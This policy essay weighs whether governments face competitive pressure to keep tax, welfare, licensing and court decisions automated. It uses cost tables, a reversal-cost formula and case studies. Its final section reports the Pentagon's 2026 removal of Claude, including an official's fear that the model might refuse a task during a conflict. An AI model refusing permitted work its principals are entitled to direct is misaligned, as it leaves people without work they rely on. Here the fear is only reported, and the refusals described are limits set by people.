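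The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) gives another reason for human judgement. Predictive systems rely on what people may do as well as what they have done, which makes fairness harder to ensure. An official who sees only a high score can't tell whether it reflects hidden income or an unusual job, so she needs to see the evidence behind it.

Tax agencies face competitive pressure to keep the scoring of returns automated, but they may not face the same pressure over the final choice of audits. An agency could test this by giving some auditors the cases that the software ranks highest and giving the others cases that experienced officials choose from the top tenth of the list. If the officials' cases raised 3% less revenue over two years, that would be a direct estimate of how much the agency loses by letting officials choose. The agency should also keep auditing a few returns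 at random, to measure evasion and to catch people who have learned how to get a low score.

### Penalties and seizures

People already make many of the decisions that follow an audit. Once an agency has found unpaid tax, it has to decide whether to impose a penalty and how to collect the debt. The IRS starts by sending letters. If those fail, employees of its Automated Collection System try to arrange payment, or an officer from a local office takes over. Taxpayers who dispute an audit can go to an appeals officer and then to court.

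If Congress required an official to approve every penalty, tax collection could weaken and revenue could fall. The US tax gap, which is the amount of tax owed that people don't pay on time, exceeds $500 billion a year, as Boning and colleagues note, or roughly 15% of the total owed. That total is therefore about $3.3 trillion, and each additional percentage point of non-payment would cost about $33 billion a year.

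The example assumes 40 million penalties a year and 15 minutes to approve each one, or 10 million hours of work. The auditors that Boning and colleagues studied earned $37 to $46 an hour, and their direct wages made up a fifth of the full cost of an audit. The table uses a wage of $40 an hour and assumes that direct wages make up the same share of the cost of approving a penalty.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly amount |
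|---|---|---|
| Tax gap grows by one percentage point | 1% of $3.3 trillion | $33 billion |
| Wages for approving every penalty | 10 million hours at $40 | $0.4 billion |
| Full cost of approving every penalty | Five times the wages | $2 billion |

If human approval widened the tax gap by one percentage point, the lost revenue would be more than 16 times the full cost of the officials. Even a 0.06-point increase would lose as much revenue as the officials cost. An agency could therefore make a strong case against reversing automation by showing that human approval increases evasion slightly.

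Anyone who claims that requiring officials to approve penalties would lose revenue has to show how the approvals cause the loss. If approval delays a penalty by three weeks, the taxpayer still has to pay it, with interest. Evasion would probably rise if officials fell so far behind that people stopped expecting penalties. That could happen if Congress required approvals without paying for them, and the IRS took the staff from audits. At the return Boning and colleagues estimate, every $100 million the IRS moved away from audits of high earners would eventually lose about $1.2 billion in revenue.

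Congress could also get more careful judgement for less money by exempting simple penalties from review by officials. A fixed fine for filing late depends mostly on a date, and an official can consider an excuse if the taxpayer offers one. Suppose 2 million of the 40 million penalties depend on harder questions, such as whether someone was careless or meant to cheat. Officials could spend an hour on each of these for $400 million a year, a fifth of the cost of spending 15 minutes on every penalty. A 1998 US law similarly requires a supervisor's written approval for many penalties but exempts those that a computer calculates automatically.

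Seizing property seems more urgent, because an evader who knows the agency is coming can empty a bank account in minutes. If he doesn't know, an official can spend an hour checking the debt before the agency freezes the account, and the evader gains nothing from the delay. If he does know, the IRS has usually told him, because US law generally requires it to give 30 days' notice and a chance to request a hearing before it takes property. The law allows faster action when the agency has reason to think that waiting would put the money at risk.

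An hour could matter in a few cases, such as when a suspected fraudster has already started moving money abroad. An agency can handle these by keeping an official on call who can order a temporary freeze, then giving another official several days to decide whether to seize the money. A mistaken freeze can stop a small business from paying its staff, so an official should look at the account before ordering even a temporary freeze.

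Automated collection can also reduce revenue when it goes wrong, as Denmark found when it had to abandon its debt collection system in 2015. An agency that collects money unlawfully may have to pay it back. It may also have to stop collecting valid debts while it identifies the invalid ones, which would benefit evaders.

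## Welfare eligibility

Benefit offices can lose money to people who claim too much, just as tax offices lose it to people who pay too little. But a new claimant usually gets nothing until the office decides, so a slow office mainly hurts people waiting for money they need.

The Department for Work and Pensions aims to decide new claims for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), Britain's main disability benefit, within 75 working days. Flanagan's *What to do if your PIP claim is delayed?* reports that it met this target for only 51% of claims in 2024–25, and that some people waited up to a year. Rizzotti and Tomlinson's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026) found that benefit appeals took 35 weeks on average in early 2026, and that 65% of PIP appeals succeeded. Someone who is refused after 75 working days and then wins an appeal of average length has waited 50 weeks, plus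 the time for a compulsory internal review before the appeal.

These delays are a good reason to want faster decisions, but no foreign state gains from them. If welfare offices face competitive pressure, it most likely comes from organised fraud, large numbers of claims written with AI, or the burden that expensive administration puts on the whole economy.

### Organised fraud

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that US unemployment insurance lost $100 billion to $135 billion to fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic, between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. The Department of Labor called that estimate too high, while the House Ways and Means Committee cited outside experts who put the loss at $400 billion. GAO's range deserves the most weight because its staff examined a sample of actual payments. They counted a payment as fraudulent only if it showed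 several signs of fraud or the beneficiary was dead, according to The Washington Times (2023).

Unemployment fraud usually involves individuals who lie about their own circumstances, but during the pandemic, criminal groups filed large numbers of claims under stolen names. GAO doesn't estimate how much of the money went to false identities. The closest figure comes from *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic*, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's review of 45 fraud cases from 2020. In 35 cases (78%) the fraudsters used a stolen identity, and in 29 (64%) at least two people conspired. One fraudster used the same stolen identity in nine states.

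Multiplying GAO's total by 78% would be a mistake because the committee counted cases, not dollars. It also drew the cases from court documents and press releases, so it included only schemes that prosecutors had found and charged. Still, the review shows that the rival existed and was often organised.

Delay helped this rival because the states had to pay quickly. They processed 15 times as many claims in the first three months of the pandemic as in the same months of 2019. If a state couldn't resolve a doubt about a claim within a week, it had to pay, and the federal government encouraged states to drop the usual one-week wait before the first payment. By May 2023, states reported recovering only $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 1% of the fraud GAO estimated.

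An official in Ohio can't see that someone has used the same Social Security number in a Texas claim, but a program that compares claims from every state can find the match in seconds. Identity checks therefore face competitive pressure to stay automated, and like matching tax records, they often don't require AI. A national database for these checks already existed, but the Department of Labor had no power to make states use it.

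The states were short of staff as well as software. Before the pandemic, support for staffing, training and claims review was at its lowest level in at least 30 years, according to AEI's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (2024). When claims surged, many states moved their fraud investigators to processing claims, which left few people to investigate suspicious ones.

Identity thieves also target people who already receive benefits. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) says that one or two of every 1,000 changes to veterans' bank details are attempts by thieves to redirect payments. An official who checked every change would have to look at 500 to 1,000 of them to find one theft. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, describes how the VA's software flags suspicious changes for investigators to review. Ending this automated sorting would help thieves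 and give officials very little extra judgement to exercise.

### Claims written with AI

Claimants can now use AI to fill in long forms. Disability Horizons' *Personal Independence Payment (PIP) Applications*, for example, promotes a chatbot that helps people complete the PIP form. If such tools led to far more claims and appeals, an agency might argue that only software could keep up.

No benefit agency appears to publish a count of AI-written claims, so the evidence has to come from total volumes. PIP appeals fell from 94,745 in 2019–20 to 86,820 in 2025–26, although applications rose by 9%. Part of that fall occurred because Scotland moved to its own system in 2022 and its appeals are no longer counted in the figures. Still, Rizzotti and Tomlinson's data show no sign of a large increase in volume.

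More recent figures are somewhat concerning. From October to December 2025, people lodged 38,000 benefit appeals, up 12%, according to Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*. Appeals over Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, rose by 35%. AI may have contributed to this rise, but it should be at least as useful for disputes over Personal Independence Payment, where appeals rose by only 4%. The tribunal also dealt with 26% fewer cases, which would have lengthened the queue even if nobody had used AI.

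PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) reports that caseloads at six British ombudsman schemes, which investigate complaints about public services, rose by between 16% and 42% in two years. Three of the six reported more submissions written with AI, but the briefing doesn't say how many. According to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*, the tribunal partly blames AI for a 70% rise in its workload over three years. Benefit offices could see a similar rise in work.

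Even so, a disabled woman who uses a chatbot to describe her condition is not a rival. If she is entitled to the benefit, a clearer form helps the official reach the right answer. More forms mean more work, but the pressure is domestic. Rizzotti and Tomlinson estimate that about 13% more tribunal capacity would have prevented the growth in the benefit backlog since 2021–22.

A fraud ring could use AI to write 100,000 false claims. But if the office allows one claim per verified person, the ring also needs 100,000 identities that pass the check. Good identity checks therefore limit the damage from AI-written fraud, however easy the claims become to write.

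AI makes written evidence less useful, because anyone can now use it to write a fluent account of back pain. This is as much a problem for software that reads forms as for officials who read them. An office can respond by holding more interviews and medical examinations, which need more staff.

### The cost to the whole economy

Even if all this is true, one could object that caseworkers are expensive. Money spent on them can't pay for ships or research, so a country with a costly welfare office might slowly fall behind its rivals.

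For a sense of scale, the US Department of Veterans Affairs paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to Thomas. US gross domestic product (GDP) is about $30 trillion a year. The table uses an assumed administrative cost of 5% of benefits and counts all of it as caseworkers' time, which exaggerates the effect of doubling that time.

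| Item | Yearly amount | Share of benefits | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability compensation | $195 billion | 100% | 0.65% |
| Administration (assumed) | $9.75 billion | 5% | 0.03% |
| Extra cost of doubling caseworkers' time | $9.75 billion | 5% | 0.03% |

An economy growing 2% a year adds 0.03% in about six days. Even if administration cost 15% of benefits, doubling it would take only about 0.1% of GDP. The effect on military strength would be even smaller. The extra $9.75 billion is about 0.2% of federal revenue, and by Gennaioli and Voth's estimate for early modern Europe, losing that much would have lowered a state's chance of winning a battle by about 0.04 percentage points.

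The objection is stronger if a government reverses automation in every programme. Ten reversals of this size would cost about 0.3% of GDP a year, which a finance ministry would notice. That is a reason to choose carefully among reversals, but a rival would gain little from any one of them.

The calculation leaves out the switching cost, the economic harm from any extra taxes, and the work that the new caseworkers would otherwise have done. It also excludes claimants' losses if the VA couldn't hire enough people and the queue grew. The effect on mistakes may be the most important omission. If the extra time prevented overpayments worth 5% of benefits, the savings would cover its cost. Caseworkers might also find that the VA underpays many veterans, and correcting this would raise spending but make the decisions more accurate.

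### Identity and need

Most of the competitive pressure in welfare falls on checking identity, and much less on judging a claimant's need, disability or household status. A fraud ring with a stolen list of names can file thousands of claims in a week and disappear. A man who exaggerates his back pain also gains from a careless decision, but he has to claim under his own name, so the office can find him later if it discovers the lie.

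The strongest objection to this split is that pandemic fraudsters lied about their work as well as their names. For nine months, self-employed people could simply declare that they had lost work because of the pandemic, and states had few ways to check their past income. A fraud ring could have recruited real people to make false declarations, and all of them would have passed an identity check.

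This objection is partly right. If another record can confirm a fact, such as a wage or a death, software should check the claim against that record before the office pays. Like identity checks, these comparisons face competitive pressure to stay automated. But records can't show how far a woman with arthritis can walk, or whether two people who share a flat are a couple. Software also had no advantage with the self-employed, because there were no records to check their claims against. In December 2020 Congress started requiring them to submit documents, which an official can read.

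The split is hardest to maintain in an emergency. When claims rise fifteenfold, officials can't judge each one in time, and the government has to choose between paying unexamined claims and leaving millions of people without an income. It could immediately pay a small amount to everyone whose identity and records match, then let officials decide the rest. Some people would still cheat, but the government would know the identity of everyone it paid.

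Matching software also makes mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme used it to demand money that people did not owe. An office can let software hold a suspicious payment for a few days, as long as the claimant can then reach an official with the authority to release it.

### The dispute over veterans' claims

The VA's use of AI became a political dispute in July 2026, and the arguments were almost entirely domestic. At a House subcommittee hearing, Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat, said the VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that its tools often gave the remaining staff incorrect information. Robert Orifici, a VA technology official, replied that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The Republican chairman, Tom Barrett, also wanted a person to make every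 decision. The disagreement was over whether the VA still had enough staff to make those decisions properly.

The VA was under pressure from a backlog, a smaller workforce and a 2022 law that required it to plan for faster and more accurate decisions. Congress wrote that law and sets the VA's budget, so the pressure was domestic.

Automated Decision Support, the tool at the centre of the dispute, collects a veteran's medical records, searches them for keywords and writes a summary. It also determines whether a claim is ready for an official or needs another medical examination first. The official then sets the level of compensation. If she relies on a summary that leaves out an important record, the software has influenced her decision. According to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, the VA was using the tool for 50,000 decisions a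 month by April 2026 and plans to extend it to 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

KSL reports that errors in gathering evidence rose from 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to 329,000 in 2026. The VA denies that the tool is to blame and says it found more errors because requests for review had quadrupled since 2020. That could explain much of the increase, but not why reviewers sent back 35% of decisions in 2026, up from 23% in 2021. However, the law also became more complicated in those years, and the VA's statistics don't separate the tool's errors from staff errors.

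People make many mistakes without AI. The VA inspector general's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that staff made at least one error in about 34% of 27,100 cases in which the VA proposed or decided to reduce a veteran's compensation. The VA also uses software to grant some survivors' death benefits with no official involved. The inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* reports that at least 2% of these automated decisions had legal errors, and at least 8,000 decisions or letters had flaws such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. The two error rates don't show that software is more accurate, because the cases were different and the VA checked automated decisions less rigorously.

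The delay also comes mainly from steps before the final decision. Of the VA's 600,000 pending claims, 80% were still waiting for evidence. In MeriTalk's *VA's OIT Staff Saving 8 Hours a Week With AI, Official Says* (2026), VA official Richelle Gibson said claims used to sit for months in boxes that moved between regional offices. She credited automated mail processing and data extraction with much of the improvement. The VA could keep software that fetches and sorts records and still give officials time to read them.

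If an examiner costs $150,000 a year including overheads, replacing the 2,700 would cost $405 million a year, or about 0.2% of what the VA pays in disability compensation. Before spending the money, Congress could ask the VA to have one group of examiners decide a sample of claims from the software's summaries and another group decide the same claims from the full records. Any conditions that only the second group found would show Congress how veterans benefit from the extra reading time.

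## Licensing and courts

Licensing agencies can face competition from other countries, but only over applicants who are able to leave. For example, a drug company facing a long wait in Boston can test its drug in Melbourne. Welfare offices don't face this competition, because someone who needs a disability benefit has to wait for her own government to decide.

### Applicants who can go elsewhere

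| Licence | Can the applicant go elsewhere? | Cost of a month's delay | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | No | Bus fares, sometimes a job | Nobody obvious |
| Building permit | Rarely, once the developer owns the land | Interest on the loan, a later opening | Another country, for a few large factories |
| Work visa | Yes, if she has offers in several countries | A month's work, sometimes the worker | Countries recruiting the same people |
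| Approval to begin a drug trial | Often | About $2 million for a small firm | Countries that host trials |

The last figure is a biotechnology company's average monthly spending, according to IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), a think-tank study. Such a company typically has enough cash for about two years, so a long delay can bankrupt it before it learns whether its drug works.

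A large developer who has borrowed $500 million at 6% to build a factory pays $2.5 million in interest for each month of delay, so she may choose a country with faster permits before she buys the land. But a government can assign a team of officials to the few projects of that size, so it doesn't have to automate permits for loft extensions to attract a chip factory.

Work visas are more exposed to competition. An engineer with offers in Seattle and Toronto may accept whichever job she can start first. Officials can still handle urgent cases quickly if someone pays for the staff. The United States promises to act on most skilled-worker petitions within 15 working days if the employer pays an extra fee. Britain kept issuing visas after it withdrew software that sorted applicants.

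Visa offices also have to stop people from entering under false names. Smugglers and foreign intelligence services gain if an office misses a forged passport, and no official could compare one applicant's fingerprints with millions of records. That comparison therefore faces real competitive pressure to stay automated. The office faces no such pressure when it judges an engineer's qualifications, because she can't start work until it decides.

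### Pressure from a published ranking

Governments also care about how investors view their permitting. From 2006 until 2021, the World Bank ranked countries by how easy it was to do business there. Countries could rise in the ranking by reducing the days, steps and fees needed for tasks such as registering a company.

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examines whether the World Bank's ranking changed regulation. More than 50 governments had committees that used the Bank's data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, those countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. They rose an average of 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. Governments that already wanted reform may have been more likely to create a committee, so the ranking may not explain the whole difference.

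The World Bank had published data for several years before it ranked every country, so Doshi and colleagues could compare the periods before and after 2006. After allowing for the existing trend, they found that the number of steps and the cost of starting a company fell somewhat faster once the ranking began. They found no clear change in the trend for the number of days, the measure automation would be most likely to improve.

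They also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals, who read the same economic facts about an unnamed country. One group also read that the country ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the group that saw the rank of 130th was about one point less willing to recommend investing than either of the other groups. The rank of 30th made no clear difference compared with no rank.

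Countries therefore do compete over reputation, and they can lose investment to rivals because of it. But the investors were responding to a ranking, which may not reflect the service companies receive. Doshi and colleagues cite research showing that companies in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than companies in higher-ranked ones, because the ranking measured what the law required. A government can improve its rank by abolishing a form while officials still decide the applications. The pressure also depends on someone publishing the ranking, and the World Bank stopped after investigators found irregularities in the data for China and several other countries.

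### Starting a drug trial

The best case for competitive pressure in licensing is permission to test a new drug in people for the first time, in a phase 1 trial. *Make US INDs Great Again* (Harding, 2026) reports that between 2020 and 2025, applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fell from 2,182 to 1,960, while phase 1 trials in China rose from 601 to 1,168. The American and Chinese figures aren't directly comparable, because the American one includes drugs that companies have already tested abroad. Harding works for a venture capital firm that would benefit from lighter regulation, but American officials also worry about the trend.

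In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded with a plan to speed up trials. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) cites competition with China throughout and repeats a warning from a national commission that the United States could lose military and economic advantages if it falls behind in biotechnology. It gives these times for starting an American trial:

| Stage | Time | Who does most of the work |
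|---|---|---|
| From requesting a first FDA meeting to applying | 380 days on average | The company |
| FDA review | 30 days | FDA officials |
| Ethics approval, hospital contracts and other preparation | Up to 13 months | Ethics boards, hospitals and the company |

Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, compared 380 days to reach a clinical trial in the United States with 220 in China. His count ends when the FDA lets the trial proceed, whereas HHS's ends when the company applies. The two definitions differ by only about a month, so China would still be well ahead on either one.

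However, China's official review is slower than the FDA's. China's regulator has 60 working days for an ordinary application and takes about 50 on average, according to CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025). In September 2025 China introduced a faster route for certain innovative drugs. It takes 30 business days, or about six weeks, according to Covington's *China Proposes to Expand 30-Day Review Pathway for Innovative Drug Trials* (2025). The FDA's review takes 30 calendar days, or just over four weeks, although Fierce Biotech's *China proposes shorter clinical trial reviews in efforts to accelerate drug development* described the two periods as matching.

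Companies that use the fast Chinese route must also promise to enrol their first participant within 12 weeks. HHS counts the 12 weeks from the application, but under the rules of the earlier pilot, published by the Shanghai Medical Products Administration, they run from approval. Under those rules, a company has about 18 weeks from application to first enrolment. An American company may need more than a year for the same steps.

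### Rules, staff and software

If the FDA replaced its reviewers with software that decided instantly, a company would save 30 days. That is less than 4% of the total time when the other stages take as long as HHS says they can.

Much of the rest comes from unclear rules. HHS says companies collect data that the FDA doesn't need because they misunderstand its requirements. Harding blames the FDA for applying its requirements inconsistently, which leads companies to collect extra data in case a reviewer asks for it. In both accounts, companies spend months on unnecessary tests because they can't be sure what the FDA will accept. IFP gives the example of laboratory tests for a new biological drug. The FDA doesn't formally require companies to validate these tests before a first trial, but many do, and developing and validating a single test can take six months to a year.

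Companies often wait up to 60 days for a first meeting with the FDA, so halving that wait would save as much time as abolishing the review. Harding reports that staff cuts have made the agency's early advice less reliable. If he is right, the FDA could speed up trials by hiring more people to answer companies' questions.

HHS attributes China's speed to regulatory reform, public investment and looser rules for some experimental treatments, not to software that decides applications. China also runs several steps at once. In the Shanghai pilot, companies had to show that a hospital had at least received the contract and an ethics committee the protocol before they applied to the national regulator. IFP explains that American ethics boards typically wait until the FDA has finished. American companies also overlapped steps a decade or two ago, without AI. Harding recalls that they prepared trial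 sites during the FDA's review, and that some treated their first participant within days of clearance.

Australia also starts first trials faster than the United States, and it relies on people to review them. Ethics committees assess the science and the ethics together, and every hospital uses a standard contract. IFP estimates that getting from choosing a drug to giving the first dose takes 19 months in Australia and 26.5 in the United States. For a small company spending $2 million a month, the 7.5-month difference costs $15 million. The estimate relies heavily on industry interviews, so the exact gap is uncertain.

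The American remedies also leave the decision to people. In a new FDA pilot, outside experts will help companies prepare their applications, and the agency will review each part as it arrives. The pilot is open to applicants until 30 October 2026. HHS is considering a single ethics review for trials at several hospitals, and the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2026) recommends standard contracts.

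These reforms could strengthen the case for automating the review later. If the whole process took 200 days, a 30-day review would be 15% of it. Suppose the FDA had automated the review and Congress then restored the 30-day human review. If the wait sent 1% of 1,960 yearly applications abroad, the United States would lose about 20 trials a year. At $4 million each, roughly the middle of IFP's range for American trials, it would lose about $80 million in annual spending. The loss would be larger if laboratories and investors followed the trials abroad.

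That would be a real penalty for being slow, though a mistaken approval could injure volunteers and make others reluctant to take part. For now, the FDA faces competitive pressure to let trials start sooner but very little to automate its decisions. It could use software to check that an application is complete and leave reviewers to judge whether the first dose is safe.

### Who can choose a court

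Most people in court can't choose another country's judges. A tenant has to fight an eviction where she lives, and a defendant has to answer a criminal charge where prosecutors bring it. If a judge takes an extra day to decide whether to release him before trial, he spends that day in jail, and no competing court gains from the delay. Courts use software that predicts whether defendants will return for trial, but they rely on it because jails are full and calendars are crowded.

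Large companies have more choice of court, because they can name one when they sign a contract. London's Commercial Court, the Singapore International Commercial Court and the courts of Dubai's international financial centre all compete for these cases, which bring work to local lawyers. Singapore and Dubai have appointed experienced judges from abroad to attract cases.

Companies want judgements that are both quick and correct. In a dispute over $200 million, a month's delay costs about $830,000 in interest at 5% a year. An extra one-percentage-point chance of wrongly losing the whole sum costs $2 million on average, which is more than the interest for a two-month delay. A court that became faster by letting software decide cases could therefore lose business if companies trusted its judgements less. Commercial courts still face competitive pressure to handle filing, translation and scheduling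 quickly, and software can do much of that work without deciding who wins.

### Lawsuits written with AI

Courts have to deal with the lawsuits they receive even when they have no competitors, and AI has made lawsuits easier to write. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports that Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that people without lawyers filed about 23,000 cases a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025. Their share of cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports a similar increase in a separate analysis of 2.8 million filings.

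AI probably explains only part of this rise. According to Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*, Shah and Levy tested 1,600 complaints for AI-generated text and found it in more than 18% of those from 2026 and almost none from before ChatGPT. If 18% of the 41,490 cases in 2025 existed only because of AI, that would be about 7,500 cases, or 40% of the increase over the earlier average. The true share could be higher, because detectors miss text that people have rewritten, and some people may sue after consulting a chatbot but write the complaint themselves. It could also be lower, because some people who used AI would have sued anyway.

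Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that treating people who use AI to file their own lawsuits as a burden blames them for using the only legal help they can afford. One of them, a software manager named Zhong who speaks English as a second language, told Law360 in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that AI had been "a game changer" for filing his own lawsuits. He isn't a rival to the court, because he also has to wait when it is slow.

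The extra cases still take work. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) describes complaints sent to a Minneapolis law firm that looked professional but made unsound legal arguments, so someone had to read them closely to find the flaws. The number of self-represented cases rose by about 80%, while total docket entries early in those cases rose by 158%, so each case produced roughly 40% more early entries than before.

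Courts could meet this demand without automating judgements. If 41,490 cases were 16.8% of the total, people filed about 247,000 federal civil cases in 2025, and the increase of 18,490 is about 7.5% of that. If each additional case took a staff lawyer 20 hours, the courts would need about 220 more lawyers. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $44 million a year, about half a percent of the federal judiciary's budget. State courts might need much more money, because they and local courts handle over 90% of American civil cases.

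Raising fees would be a cruder remedy because it would deter people with good claims as well as bad ones. The federal filing fee is already $405, about twice what most state courts charge, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, and it didn't prevent the increase. Courts could instead limit the length of complaints, require permission for repeated motions and make everyone confirm that the cases they cite exist. Software can check the citations, leaving judges to decide what to do about false ones.

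Letting software decide the cases could make the problem worse, because someone with access to similar software could test 1,000 versions of a complaint and file the one most likely to win. Judges can also be fooled, but a litigant can't test drafts on them before filing.

### Forged evidence

Forgers, particularly those seeking money from the government, are clearer rivals than people who write their own complaints. In August 2026 an appeals board found that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). A legal expert told Robles the government was "fully unprepared for how bad" this kind of fraud would become. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing lawsuit after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness.

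Two cases don't show how common forgery is, and in both, people raised the alarm. But a contractor can now produce hundreds of convincing invoices in an afternoon, and officials would struggle to check them all by eye. Comparing invoices with bank and delivery records therefore faces real pressure to stay automated, much like matching tax returns. A judge can still decide whether a mismatch is fraud or a bookkeeping error, because the government can usually withhold the disputed money until she rules.

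### China's automated courts

China has gone further than most countries in bringing software into its courts. More than 3,000 courts there use some form of "smart court" system, according to Wu's *Techno-Federalism*. Since 2019, a court in Hangzhou has used a program called Xiao Zhi in simple civil disputes. It schedules hearings, checks litigants' information, calculates damages and enters default judgements, usually when one side doesn't respond.

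Shenzhen's intermediate court launched a system in 2024 that does more of the judge's work. It draws on past cases, builds profiles of the litigants and recommends orders to the presiding judge, mostly in contract and commercial disputes. Wu calls it China's first fully automated trial programme, but he describes it as sending recommendations to a judge. Whether the judge is really deciding the case depends on how often she changes what the system recommends.

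In a December 2022 directive, China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts to use AI widely and integrate it fully by 2030, but said that AI may not replace judges however advanced it becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, remain responsible for their judgements, and can stop using an AI tool at any time.

That rule protects human judgement only if judges feel free to disagree. The same directive calls for AI to assess whether lower-court judges follow the Supreme People's Court's ethics codes and guiding cases. A judge who expects software to report her when she departs from them may accept its recommendation despite her doubts.

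Three motives could explain why Chinese courts automated. The first is caseload, as the courts received about 45 million cases in 2023, or roughly 350 per judge. The second is central control. Scholars whom Wu cites argue that smart courts strengthen the Communist Party's oversight by limiting judges' discretion. Both are domestic pressures. The third is the interest of technology companies, which gain influence and access to government data when courts depend on their software.

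Foreign rivalry is harder to find. China wants to lead the world in AI, and its courts give Chinese companies a place to develop and sell it. The World Bank's ranking also counted the days needed to enforce a contract, so faster courts could have helped China attract investors. But most smart-court cases are small claims and online shopping disputes, and other countries gain little if these take longer to resolve. This record contains no evidence that other countries must automate their judges because China has automated some of the work that supports its own.

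## What a reversal costs, with cases

An agency that faces no rival can still object that a reversal would be too expensive. To check that objection, and to compare one function with another, a legislature needs a total for each:

cost over *T* years = *S* + *T* × (*R* + *P* − *H*)

*S* is the switching cost, which the government pays once. The other parts recur every year. *R* is the extra running cost, mostly wages. *P* is the lag penalty, and *H* is the harm avoided because officials make fewer mistakes than the software did. *H* is negative if they make more. If *H* is larger than *R* + *P*, the reversal pays for itself after *S* / (*H* − *R* − *P*) years.

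Suppose an agency lets software decide 100,000 disability claims a year, and parliament wants 200 caseworkers to decide them instead. The figures are invented.

| Part | Where the figure comes from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | $12 million to hire and train 200 people, $3 million to end the software contract, $5 million for a temporary backlog | $20 million once |
| Extra running cost | $20 million in pay and overheads, minus $4 million for software | $16 million a year |
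| Lag penalty | Identity checks stay automated, so fraud rings gain little | $1 million a year |
| Harm avoided | 3,000 fewer wrong refusals at $7,000 each | $21 million a year |

This reversal gains $4 million a year, pays for itself after five years and leaves the country $20 million better off after ten. But if a wrong refusal does $5,000 of harm instead of $7,000, the reversal loses $2 million a year and costs $40 million over the decade. A budget office that ignored the harm because it falls on claimants, not the treasury, would put the ten-year cost at $190 million.

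Economists would also discount the later years. At 3% a year, ten annual gains of $4 million are worth about $34 million today, which reduces the net ten-year gain from $20 million to $14 million. Discounting affects the result much less than the cost of a wrong refusal does.

### Estimating the parts

An agency can estimate most of the switching cost from its records of what it paid to recruit and train people. It is more likely to forget what staff have built on top of the software, such as templates, automatic reports and links to other databases, which somebody has to rebuild or replace. Security approval for new systems takes time too. Contractors may have to change their own systems, and that expense appears in the agency's accounts only when they raise their prices. If the agency keeps the software running alongside the new caseworkers for a few months, it pays for both.

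To calculate the extra running cost, the agency should subtract everything it spends on automation, including licences, data cleaning and the people who handle complaints about the software. Leaving out the $4 million in the example would overstate that cost by a quarter.

The lag penalty should cover only the tasks that officials take back.

The harm a reversal would avoid is the hardest part to measure. The agency could give trained officials a random sample of claims without showing them the software's answers, then ask a panel to settle any disagreements between the two. If the panel found that the software wrongly refused 8% of claims and the officials 5%, a reversal would prevent a net 3,000 wrong refusals per 100,000 claims. The agency should also compare wrong approvals, and add the savings on appeals and lawsuits and the value of having people who can keep working when a system fails,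 as Ukraine's civil registry offices did on paper.

The cost of a reversal shouldn't include refunds for past mistakes. If software has taken money from people unlawfully, the government owes it back whether or not it keeps the software, and a reversal only stops the debt from growing.

### The Pentagon removes Claude

The best-documented recent removal of AI from government began in February 2026, when the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude was the first model approved for classified military networks, according to Military Times, and Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025.

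The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said his alarm began with the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic asked Palantir after the raid whether its AI had been used. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael worried that the software might refuse a task in the next conflict and leave American forces at risk.

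On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, and Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed his department to declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider. He therefore planned from the start to change suppliers and never proposed that officers work without AI.

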